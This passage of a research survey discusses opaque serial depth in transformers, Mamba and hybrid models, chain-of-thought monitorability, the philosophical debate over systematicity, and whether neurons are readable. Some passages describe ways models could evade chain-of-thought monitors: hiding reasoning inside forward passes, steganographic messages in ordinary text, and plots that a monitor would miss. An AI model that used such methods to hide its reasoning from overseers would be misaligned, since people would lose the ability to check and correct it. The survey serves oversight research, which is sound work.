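| Transformer with 10,000 steps of hidden reasoning | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ | about 17 million |
| Model with a lasting hidden memory | no bound from $L$, $T$ and $D$ | none |

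For the transformer, the calculation is 60 × (16.6 + 12), or about 1,700. In a recurrent network, the state at each token depends on the state at the previous one, so a hidden path can run through all 100,000 tokens as well as the layers. That gives 100,060 × 12, or about 1.2 million.

The third row is for latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its final vector back into its first layer $T_{\text{cot}}$ times. Each time adds the depth of a whole pass. The last row is for a model that stores vectors during one conversation and reads them back in another. If it can process them further and store the result, the chain can grow for as long as people use the model.

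### Why Mamba is not as deep as it looks

The 1.2 million is an upper bound for recurrent networks in general, and models such as Mamba can be far shallower. These models update their state by a linear rule, so a computer can combine several updates into one before computing the state they apply to.

Suppose each update halves the state and adds the new input, and the inputs are 8, 4, 2 and 6. Starting from zero and taking the tokens in order, the state goes 8, 8, 6, 9. That takes four updates in a row. But halving $h$ and adding 8, then halving again and adding 4, is the same as the single update $0.25h + 8$. The last two updates likewise combine into $0.25h + 7$. The computer can work out both of these at the same time. Combining them gives

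$$0.25\,(0.25h + 8) + 7 = 0.0625h + 9,$$

which is 9 when the starting state is zero, as before. Four tokens took two rounds, and 100,000 tokens would take 17. This works because the update depends on the tokens but not on the current state. If each update also applied a nonlinear function such as ReLU to the state, the computer generally couldn't combine the updates so simply.

Opaque serial depth depends on what a model computes, not on how the software runs it. Mamba's depth should therefore be calculated from the parallel method, even though Mamba usually updates its state one token at a time when generating text.

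Mamba's shallowness also limits what it can do. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) studied problems like following a ball under one of five cups. If the ball starts in position 5 and someone swaps positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, it ends up in position 3. An ordinary nonlinear recurrent network can follow any number of such swaps with a single layer, by updating its record of the ball's position after each one.

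"The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" (Merrill et al., 2024) studies tasks that require tracking a changing state, such as working out the final order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. It proves, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that Mamba and an older state-space model, S4, can't do this for sequences of every length with a fixed number of layers. The same limit applies to transformers. In the paper's experiments, transformers and both state-space models needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while a simple recurrent network needed only one. So Mamba, like a transformer, may have to write down intermediate results on long problems, and replacing a transformer with Mamba wouldn't remove much of the oversight advantage that written reasoning provides.

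Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, studied DeltaNet and RWKV-7, newer linear models whose updates can mix the numbers in the state with each other. These models learned to multiply a long series of matrices, which transformers and Mamba did not. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 still need only about 3 times the depth of a transformer for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens.

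For nonlinear recurrent networks, the factor is probably 16 to 20 if the state holds numbers of limited precision, and more if it doesn't. That is much less than the 1.2 million in the table might suggest. But the circuits that get the factor this low have to track every possible value of the state at once, which is infeasible for a state with thousands of numbers. Only the nonlinear networks did well on a test of whether points in a graph were connected, so they can use some of their extra depth.

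Depth alone also doesn't determine how much a model has to write. Steifer (2026) proved this with a toy task for hybrid models in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*. The model reads a string of zeros and ones, then a position. It must return the digit at that position, flipped if the string contains an odd number of ones. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1 and position 2, the digit is 0 and there are three ones, so the answer is 1.

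A hybrid of DeltaNet and attention layers can do this without writing any intermediate steps. The DeltaNet layer tracks whether the number of ones is odd or even, and the attention layers look up the digit. A model with only attention layers has to write more steps as the string grows, assuming it stores numbers with fixed precision. A model with only DeltaNet layers fails once the string is too long for its state, however many steps it writes.

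This proof shows what a hybrid could do, but it doesn't establish what trained hybrids actually do. It still weakens the argument for monitoring hybrids through their written reasoning, because a hybrid may be able to perform some steps internally that a transformer would have to write out, even though the hybrid is only moderately deeper.

### Do mixture-of-experts models have less depth?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound on a model's depth from its code in a few seconds. They used it to test whether splitting the feed-forward blocks into experts makes a model shallower. A mixture-of-experts design with 28 layers had a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses all its weights for every token. The two models use a similar number of parameters per token, so the team concluded that experts probably reduce depth.

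But Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers. Scaling its figure down to 28 layers would give about 6,600, so the difference in layers accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. The two bounds also use very different text lengths, 512 and 128,000 tokens, but this matters much less.

Later figures suggest the opposite. In their work on DiffusionGemma, Engels and colleagues used the same program on Gemma 4 and got a depth of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter dense one. This comparison is also misleading, because the program counts sorting that contributes nothing to the model's reasoning. The software sorts the tokens by expert so that it can run the experts efficiently, then puts them back in order.

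Neither comparison shows how experts affect depth. Experts let developers add parameters without adding layers, so a mixture-of-experts model could well be shallower than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, because it would have fewer layers.

### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which steps someone calls readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people or other models can answer questions about the reasoning from a step alone, or looking at how the model learned to produce that step. A step is more likely to be readable if training rewarded the model for imitating human text there than if training mainly rewarded whatever helped solve hard problems.

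In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at the safety organisation Redwood Research turned the second idea into a stricter rule. They count a step as readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images. The rule also requires that developers do not later add new outputs without such meaning, retrain the model to use its words as a code for something else, or adjust the tokens during training as if they were continuous numbers, as they do with a model's internal vectors. The longest path between steps that meet this standard is the model's natural-language-rooted depth, or NLS depth.

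Some designs pass on a blend of tokens, such as 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blend readable, because it consists of ordinary tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such blends when it learned from human text. If a model took 1,000 steps of this kind, its depth would be roughly 1,000 times as large under Sheffield and colleagues' stricter rule as under the other.

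The rule is lenient in another respect, because a model's NLS depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning gradually turns its chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that a company can calculate NLS depth before it trains a model. They recommend using it alongside direct tests of monitorability.

They also allow an operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, which makes the count lower. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and $S$ tokens, they get approximately

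$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17),$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The earlier example, with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 100,000 tokens, comes to 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920.

No open model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000 on this measure. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so models that use 16 times as many are about twice as deep. At the recent pace of scaling, depth doubles every three to four years. A company that switched to hidden reasoning could increase depth a thousandfold in one release.

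Looped transformers fall in between, since running the same layers twice roughly doubles the depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relays the argument that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

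Outsiders can't check such statements without details of the design. Redwood Research wants companies to publish a policy explaining which architectures they think would make models harder to monitor, what evidence would change their minds, and how they weigh monitorability against performance.

### What a bound on depth leaves open

All the published depth figures are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is generally too hard. For Gemma 3 1B, the automatic program gives 5,728, the calculation by hand gives 4,490, and Sheffield and colleagues' method gives 1,954. The figures differ partly because the methods count different things as one operation, and partly because some circuits were arranged more cleverly than others. A lower figure for one model than another is therefore weak evidence that its shallowest circuit is shallower, unless the same people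 calculated both figures in the same way.

A long path may also do very little. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a routine that repeatedly rescales small tables of numbers adds about 12,200 steps to the longest path. Each run works on just 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do any hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They are less sure about Kimi K3, whose unusual depth comes from a form of linear attention. They find this depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from more ordinary layers.

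For safety, an upper bound is more useful than a lower bound because it limits how long a hidden line of reasoning could be. But nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan would take, so there is no known bound below which a model is safe. A shallow model can also consider many plans in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues expect that serious plots would still require a model to develop and revise one plan over many steps, which would have to appear in its chain of thought.

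A monitor might still miss incriminating reasoning, because a model could do that part within a single forward pass and write down only the harmless part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a transformer can undetectably hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that developers could eventually train a model to do so. In the tests they cite, though, models that needed their chain of thought for a task struggled to evade a monitor.

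Models can also get better at using the depth they already have. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that recent progress in solving problems without written steps is already casting doubt on the future of chain-of-thought monitoring. A model could make such progress without any change to its architecture or its opaque serial depth.

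## The view from philosophy that thought needs symbolic structure, and its critics

A written chain of thought is readable because it consists of words, which keep roughly the same meaning from one sentence to another. Some philosophers hold that all thinking, written down or not, needs parts that keep their meaning in this way. If they are right, people who interpret neural networks should expect to find such parts in any network that thinks, and it might be wiser to build machines out of them from the start.

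The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known case for this view in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. (Connectionism is the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks.) Their argument has four steps.

1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Nobody has a mind that manages the one and draws a blank at the other.
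2. Classical symbol systems explain this, because their complex representations contain their parts. The formula L(j, m), for John's loving Mary, contains a symbol for each person and one for the relation. A system that can build it already has everything it needs for L(m, j).
3. Networks don't guarantee it. A network consists of nodes with weighted connections, and someone could wire it to represent both thoughts or only one of them.
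4. So if a network does think systematically, it must be implementing a symbol system, and the symbols explain its thinking.

The same is true of inference. A symbol system can infer "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" from "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" by replacing "Ann" with "someone", and the same rule works for every name in every position. A network might learn to make this inference about Ann but not about Bill.

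Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to the idea that networks implement symbols in the brain. They wanted to know why minds are systematic, which is a different question from whether a given machine behaves systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could memorize the four as a list and use them all correctly. But if every speaker knows all four and nobody knows just three, the list doesn't explain why.

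*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed to tell whether a speaker has learned a grammar or a list of sentences. In a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences, one speaker might know 20 word meanings and a rule for combining them, while another might know 100 unrelated sentence meanings. His test was to teach each speaker a sentence with a new name, Fz, and check whether they then understand Gz and Hz, which combine that name with other predicates. One could also look inside the speaker, which was impractical with people but is possible with a language model.

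The argument is about human minds, but it also matters for transparency, because a researcher can identify the parts of a thought in a classical system. The researcher could find the symbol m in L(j, m), replace it with another symbol, and predict the resulting thought.

### John and Mary in one block of numbers

Connectionists replied early on that they had never given up on structure. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) pointed to numerous attempts to build structured representations in networks. The proposal researchers still use most is Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation.

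It gives each word a filler vector and each position in the structure a role vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which produces a small table. The whole representation is the sum of these tables:

$$T = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}.$$

For "John loves Mary", let the fillers be (1, 2) for John and (3, 1) for Mary, and let the roles be (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the beloved. (A third role would hold the verb.) Then

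$$T = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this table by (1, 0) recovers the lover:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},$$

which is John. Multiplying by (0, 1) gives (3, 1), which is Mary. For "Mary loves John" the two columns trade places. Simply adding the fillers would give (4, 3) for both sentences, with no trace of who loves whom.

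With these roles, each person has a separate column, so one can point to John almost as easily as in a symbol system. But the roles could just as well be (1, 1) and (1, −1). The table for "John loves Mary" is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and none of its numbers belongs to John or Mary alone. Multiplying by (0.5, 0.5) still gives (1, 2), and multiplying by (0.5, −0.5) gives (3, 1). Such decoding vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. A network could therefore hold a perfectly structured thought while a researcher who looked at its neurons one at a time saw no structure at all.

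Classicists doubt that recoverable parts are enough. Millière and Buckner explain that, for Fodor, the parts of a thought must themselves help cause what happens next, whereas in a network the individual activations seem to do the causing. This objection is weaker if a later layer carries out the decoding multiplication, because John's vector then does affect the output. Smolensky did accept, as Goodale and Mascarenhas stress, that symbol systems get systematicity almost automatically, while achieving it in a network takes considerable ingenuity.

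### Symbols don't guarantee it either

David Chalmers objected in 1993 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. All sides agree that a network can implement a symbol system, but such a network still consists of nodes and weighted connections. If those features ruled out systematicity, they would rule it out in networks that implement symbol systems too. Russin and colleagues note that Fodor and Pylyshyn never say why these networks should be exempt from the argument.

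The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa questioned the claim that classical systems explain systematicity. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell his example of a symbol-processing machine that has words for John, Mary, Jane and loving. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reverse sentences. All its representations consist of meaningful parts, yet it can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. Letting it build longer sentences out of shorter ones would ensure that it can negate any sentence it has, but not that it can swap the names.

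A classicist can add the assumption that the rules treat all names alike. Aizawa compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to stipulate that their orbits keep in line with the Sun, although nothing else in his theory required it. Copernicus's model needs no such stipulation, because the observation follows from the arrangement of the planets. By that standard, neither symbols nor networks explain systematicity, since both need a stipulation. The philosopher Robert Hadley had noticed the same symmetry but concluded that both theories explain systematicity, given suitable extra assumptions. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, replies that an arbitrary assumption explains nothing, even if the right result follows from it.

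Goodale and Mascarenhas defend the classical side by appealing to simplicity. Creating gaps like these requires extra restrictions, for example on which names may fill which position, and these complicate the grammar, so symbol systems are systematic by default. This is reasonable, but it means that systematicity is only expected of symbol systems, not guaranteed, and training can give us reason to expect it of networks too. With five verbs and 77 nouns that can serve as subject or object, there are nearly 30,000 possible sentences of the type "the actor will see the chef", but only 159 pairings of a word with a role. A network that learns the pairings needs far less storage and far fewer examples than one that learns each sentence separately.

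Eponon and colleagues use Aizawa's argument against current AI. They regard chain-of-thought prompting and training on human feedback as stipulations like Ptolemy's, which correct the behaviour of an architecture that doesn't itself guarantee systematic thought. But if Aizawa is right, a symbolic architecture would need stipulations too. Some of their evidence is also dated. They cite networks' poor performance on new combinations of familiar words in SCAN, a test in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Millière and Buckner reported in 2024 that many transformers had since reached good to perfect scores on SCAN and similar tests, some through design changes and others through different training.

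### Why the architecture settles little

Millière and Buckner think philosophers can't settle most of these questions from a network's design, size, training data and training objective, because these leave open what the network will learn. They warn against concluding that a model can't reason because it "only" multiplies matrices or predicts the next token, which they call the redescription fallacy. A piano is a collection of hammers that hit strings, but it can still produce harmony. The critic has to show that matrix multiplication can't implement reasoning.

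Good behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up prepared answers in an enormous memory. Millière and Buckner argue that language models do more than look up answers, because they blend patterns from their training into new text. Finding out how they work takes experiments on their internal workings.

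Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that a successful probe isn't enough to show that a model represents a feature. The probe shows that an activation carries information about the feature, but ripples on a pond also carry information about the block letters someone threw in, and the pond represents nothing. Researchers also need to show that the activation influences the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and that the model can get the feature wrong.

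One experiment they describe comes close to meeting these conditions. In "the chef that the actors admire is tired", the verb must agree with "chef" and not with the nearer "actors". Ravfogel and colleagues altered the vectors in the language model BERT so that they wrongly marked a word as inside or outside the clause "that the actors admire". BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs changed as linguistic theory predicts. This is good evidence that BERT had learned to use grammatical structure that no one had built into it.

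### A small transformer and some coloured discs

The recent papers arguing that the challenge still stands focus on one claim to have met it. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a series of made-up languages in which nonsense words stood for coloured discs or for operations on them. For each language, the model received a few examples and then had to translate a new phrase. One colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, so using it with the operations required a new combination. They reported human-like accuracy and presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

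Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the same trained model on other phrases. Suppose blue is the colour that appeared only by itself. "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red. "Thrice" repeats a colour three times, and "after" swaps the two sides. "Red surround blue after blue thrice" should therefore give three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. The model handled a nearly identical phrase in the original study, but it translated this one correctly under only 46% of the possible assignments of words to colours, or 70% if one accepts a second way of grouping the words. Its accuracy ranged from 62% when green was the colour that appeared only by itself to 16% when yellow was. Of 100 random phrases, it translated 51 correctly under every assignment and 25 under none.

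The model's training included only operations that produce two to eight discs, and it couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even just once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained the model without four-disc operations, it couldn't reliably learn those either, though its training still included shorter and longer ones.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 validation languages combined operations in a way that had already occurred in training, so the model could have memorized these combinations. On its worst language, it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice" and answered 41% of the questions correctly.

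These results undermine Lake and Baroni's claim about their model. They are much weaker evidence for Woydt and colleagues' general conclusion that neural networks haven't yet learned to combine things systematically, because they come from a small network with a tiny vocabulary. GPT-4 scored 58% on the task, but it is an old model. No one has tested people on the new phrases, although Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better.

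### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

Even a perfect score would not have settled Fodor and Pylyshyn's question, which was about what underlies the behaviour. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that most tests of neural networks measure only behaviour, and that many measure an undemanding kind of behaviour.

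Hadley proposed a scale in 1994 for measuring how systematically a model handles language. A model trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" shows weak systematicity if it can process "Mary loves John", where each name is in a position it already occupied in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with clauses inside them. Strong systematicity requires handling a word in a position where it never occurred in training. Researchers can't test a large commercial model for this without knowing all of its training data.

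A model's failure on a test can also be misleading. COGS, a test of turning sentences into logical formulas, seemed to show that transformers couldn't handle unfamiliar structures. But the same models did much better on a later version that removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas without changing their meaning, so the notation had caused part of the original failure.

The evidence about what produces the behaviour is mixed. Vegner and colleagues cite Feng and Steinhardt, who found vectors that large models use to tie an entity to its attributes. They also cite an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues on a transformer whose training problems all combined a few hidden quantities. A probe could read those quantities from the activations, but the model didn't use them on unfamiliar combinations and failed. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that received the quantities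 explicitly.

The two camps also disagree about what would meet the challenge. Vegner and colleagues say that a network with systematic behaviour but no systematic representations would refute Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodale and Mascarenhas want an explanation of why such networks have to be systematic, which a discovery about one trained model can't provide. If researchers found structured representations in a transformer, a classicist could still say that the model merely implements a symbol system. This makes little difference to someone trying to interpret the model, because the structure is equally useful under either description.

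### How transformers keep track of who did what

*Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets the attention formula as a loose form of binding, in which a token's key represents its role, such as subject or object, and its value represents the filler. This matches Smolensky's scheme best when the keys for different roles are nearly at right angles and the head puts most of its weight on a few tokens. The interpretation shows that attention could bind roles to fillers this way, but not that trained heads have learned to do so.

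In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) recorded trained models' vectors for whole sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" (in the language models, the activations at the full stop). They then fitted a tensor product formula to these vectors, using only the three content words and their roles as input. The formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the vectors from three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and more than 90% in those from three models designed to represent sentences.

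Zhang and McCoy then intervened on the models' activations. After "the linguist will see the student", a model should complete "the student will be seen by the" with "linguist". Replacing a suitable activation with one from a run about an actor changes the answer to "actor". Instead of doing this second run, Zhang and McCoy used their formula to calculate the difference between the two activations. The effects across layers and positions had correlations above 0.999 with those of ordinary replacement in all three language models.

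This is strong evidence that the contributions of subject, verb and object add up, but weaker evidence that the model uses the same "actor" vector in both roles, which systematicity requires. The formula had 128 numbers for each filler and only 82 words to represent, so it could have given "actor as subject" and "actor as object" unrelated vectors. The formula also worked for pairings of word and role that Zhang and McCoy had left out when fitting it, which is more relevant to systematicity. They describe that experiment as exploratory, and all the sentences had the same simple form.

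Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, asked whether a person could read these roles. They gave models sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and asked who treated someone. In their worked example, "doctor" had a probability of 99% after that sentence and 8% after "The lawyer treated the doctor". The model also named the right person in passive sentences, though less confidently when the doctor was the one being treated.

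They then trained probes to tell from the activations at the end of the sentence whether a person was acting or being acted on. One probe used the whole residual stream, and another used only the part that the Jacobian lens can translate into words, which is the part a human monitor would see. The table shows how often each probe was right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the probe could use | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
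|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| What the lens leaves out | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random directions, as many as the lens uses | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| What the lens can put into words | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The models clearly had the information, but almost none of it was in the readable part. The information may not be very general. Probes trained on some pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, did poorly on new pairs, such as driver and passenger. They scored about 60% at the noun itself and only 28% at the end of the sentence, which is worse than guessing. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the 28% to the set-up of the test. The 60% suggests that the models have at most a weak general marker for "the one who acts", or that these probes are bad at finding it.

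The readable part sometimes matters for roles. When Dawlah and colleagues removed its ten most active directions at the noun, Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on who did what fell from 99% to 74%, though the model could still identify which person matched a professional cue. They found no comparable damage specific to roles in the other two models.

### Systematic and readable are different properties

Systematicity is a kind of competence, and a model can have it without being transparent. The sentences about the doctor and the lawyer show this on a small scale, since the models answered correctly even though the lens did not reveal the roles. Blockhead, by contrast, has no structured thoughts, yet anyone could trace each of its replies to an entry in its memory. Queloz, in *Systematic AI and the Function of Systematizing Thought*, likewise treats systematicity as something the debate over interpretability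 leaves out.

So the 1988 argument only modestly supports symbolic designs and neurosymbolic ones, which combine symbols with neural networks. A designer who writes the rule that any name can fill either position does get systematic behaviour wherever that rule applies, and can point to the name in memory. Woydt and colleagues want models that learn symbolic representations, partly because researchers could then inspect them. But a symbol learned from data has no label, so someone still has to work out what it stands for. Millière and Buckner note that continuous vectors, unlike discrete symbols, let a network apply what it has learned about one word to similar words and avoid searching through a vast number of separate combinations.

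The argument is more useful as advice about what to look for in existing networks. A monitor that lists the active concepts "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" can't distinguish a model planning to deceive the user from a user planning to deceive the model. It would also have to recover who fills each role, as multiplying by (1, 0) recovers John.

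## Whether the neurons of a transformer have readable meanings

A monitor needs meaningful units inside the model before it can tell who is deceiving whom. A transformer's neurons are the obvious candidates because nobody has to train a second network to find them. But by 2023 many interpretability researchers had decided that neurons were too muddled to interpret, so the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

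In 2026 several teams reported that neurons are much easier to read than people had thought. If they are right, there is less reason to train a model specially to be transparent, or to replace the transformer. But readable neurons wouldn't make the transformer more interpretable than every alternative, because hybrids and DiffusionGemma also have neurons in feed-forward blocks.

### The case against neurons in 2023

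Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. As Cammarata recalls, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) still holds that one can very rarely match a single neuron to a single concept.

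Bricken and colleagues also argued that designers couldn't get rid of the problem by changing the architecture. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron comes on only in situation A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. If it comes on in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two. The average losses are

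$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

The neuron with two meanings gives a lower loss, so training favours it even though nothing here is in superposition. The team had also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and some neurons still had several meanings.

The argument shows that a neuron will cover more than one thing when neurons are scarce. But the loss is the same whichever two situations share the neuron, so the argument leaves open whether networks group related things or arbitrary ones. If A and B are two kinds of car, "car" is a good label for the neuron. Cammarata's essay is mainly about which kind of grouping occurs.

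### Ordinary changes that made neurons clearer

Some evidence suggests that architecture affects how readable neurons are. In 2022 Anthropic replaced the usual activation function in the feed-forward blocks with one called SoLU. In a blinded experiment, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis about their meaning rose from 35% to 60%, while the models performed about as well. The gain was smaller in the largest models. The researchers warned that SoLU might hide some features by shrinking them until a later rescaling step restored them, which would make the network look easier to interpret than it was.

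Even the lower of those figures is far above the 1.7% from OpenAI's project. The studies used different models and different tests, and finding a plausible hypothesis quickly is easier than writing a description that predicts a neuron's activations. Percentages of "interpretable neurons" from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model that early interpretability researchers studied closely. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural changes that the field had since adopted to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. After retraining, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the old result on architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and on weak tools that made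 those layers look less interpretable than they were.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, so that one neuron might respond to many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. This counts against the idea that small networks are forced to store unrelated concepts together, since their neurons should then have been the most confusing.

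This is a good test of the claim about InceptionV1 because the size and the data stayed fixed. It also undermines one of the examples that had persuaded the field. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they took this to be superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. The test doesn't show that language models work the same way, and "easily interpretable" is still a person's judgement.

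According to Cammarata, a neuron's seemingly random mix of triggers often results from how it developed during training. One neuron learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

### Gates and poles

The neurons in many current language models are slightly more complicated than the ones described earlier. Each computes two weighted sums of the residual vector $h$ and multiplies them, after passing one through a function called SiLU:

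$$a = \text{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h), \qquad \text{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The first factor acts as a gate. If $g\cdot h$ is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 when the second sum is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. If $g\cdot h$ is −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, so a second sum of 2 produces an activation of −0.28 and the neuron has almost no effect.

A neuron adds its fixed direction to the residual stream when its activation is large and positive, and subtracts it when the activation is large and negative, so the two signs can serve different functions. Cammarata calls each sign a pole of the neuron.

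In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. A neuron can have a different job at each pole, so the estimate does not imply that 90% of neurons have one meaning.

The figure also depends on what counts as one job and on how many of the weaker activations one examines. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. It also seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that "boat" was often the next word. Cammarata warns that the percentage is only a rough guide. The more important claim is that neurons rarely combine things for no reason.

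### Why earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a mistake in how earlier studies compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. Those studies used the outputs of the feed-forward block, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons. Each output is a sum over thousands of neurons, which helps explain why the outputs were hard to interpret. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately before this mixing, which gives a network some reason to put meaningful quantities in individual neurons.

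They compared the two on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does" and not "do". The model was Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked its neurons by estimated importance, kept the top ones, and froze all the others at their average activations. If $m$ is how much higher the model scores the right verb form than the wrong one, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{all frozen}}}{m_{\text{full model}} - m_{\text{all frozen}}}.$$

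For example, if $m$ is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron frozen and 4.8 with only the chosen neurons running, the faithfulness is 3.8 divided by 4, or 95%. The team also froze the chosen neurons and let the rest run. If the model then does no better than with everything frozen, there is no second mechanism outside the circuit that can do the task alone.

Measuring before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though neurons still did slightly worse than autoencoder features. With a better method of estimating importance, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and the neuron circuits were as small as those made of autoencoder features. Neurons also need no error node, because they are the model's own parts and leave nothing out.

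Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

These are narrow tasks, and a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites standard evaluations in which learned features score as more interpretable than individual neurons. But it also reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so some of what researchers found with transcoders may have been visible in the neurons themselves.

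### Can a description predict a neuron?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, tested neurons more thoroughly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

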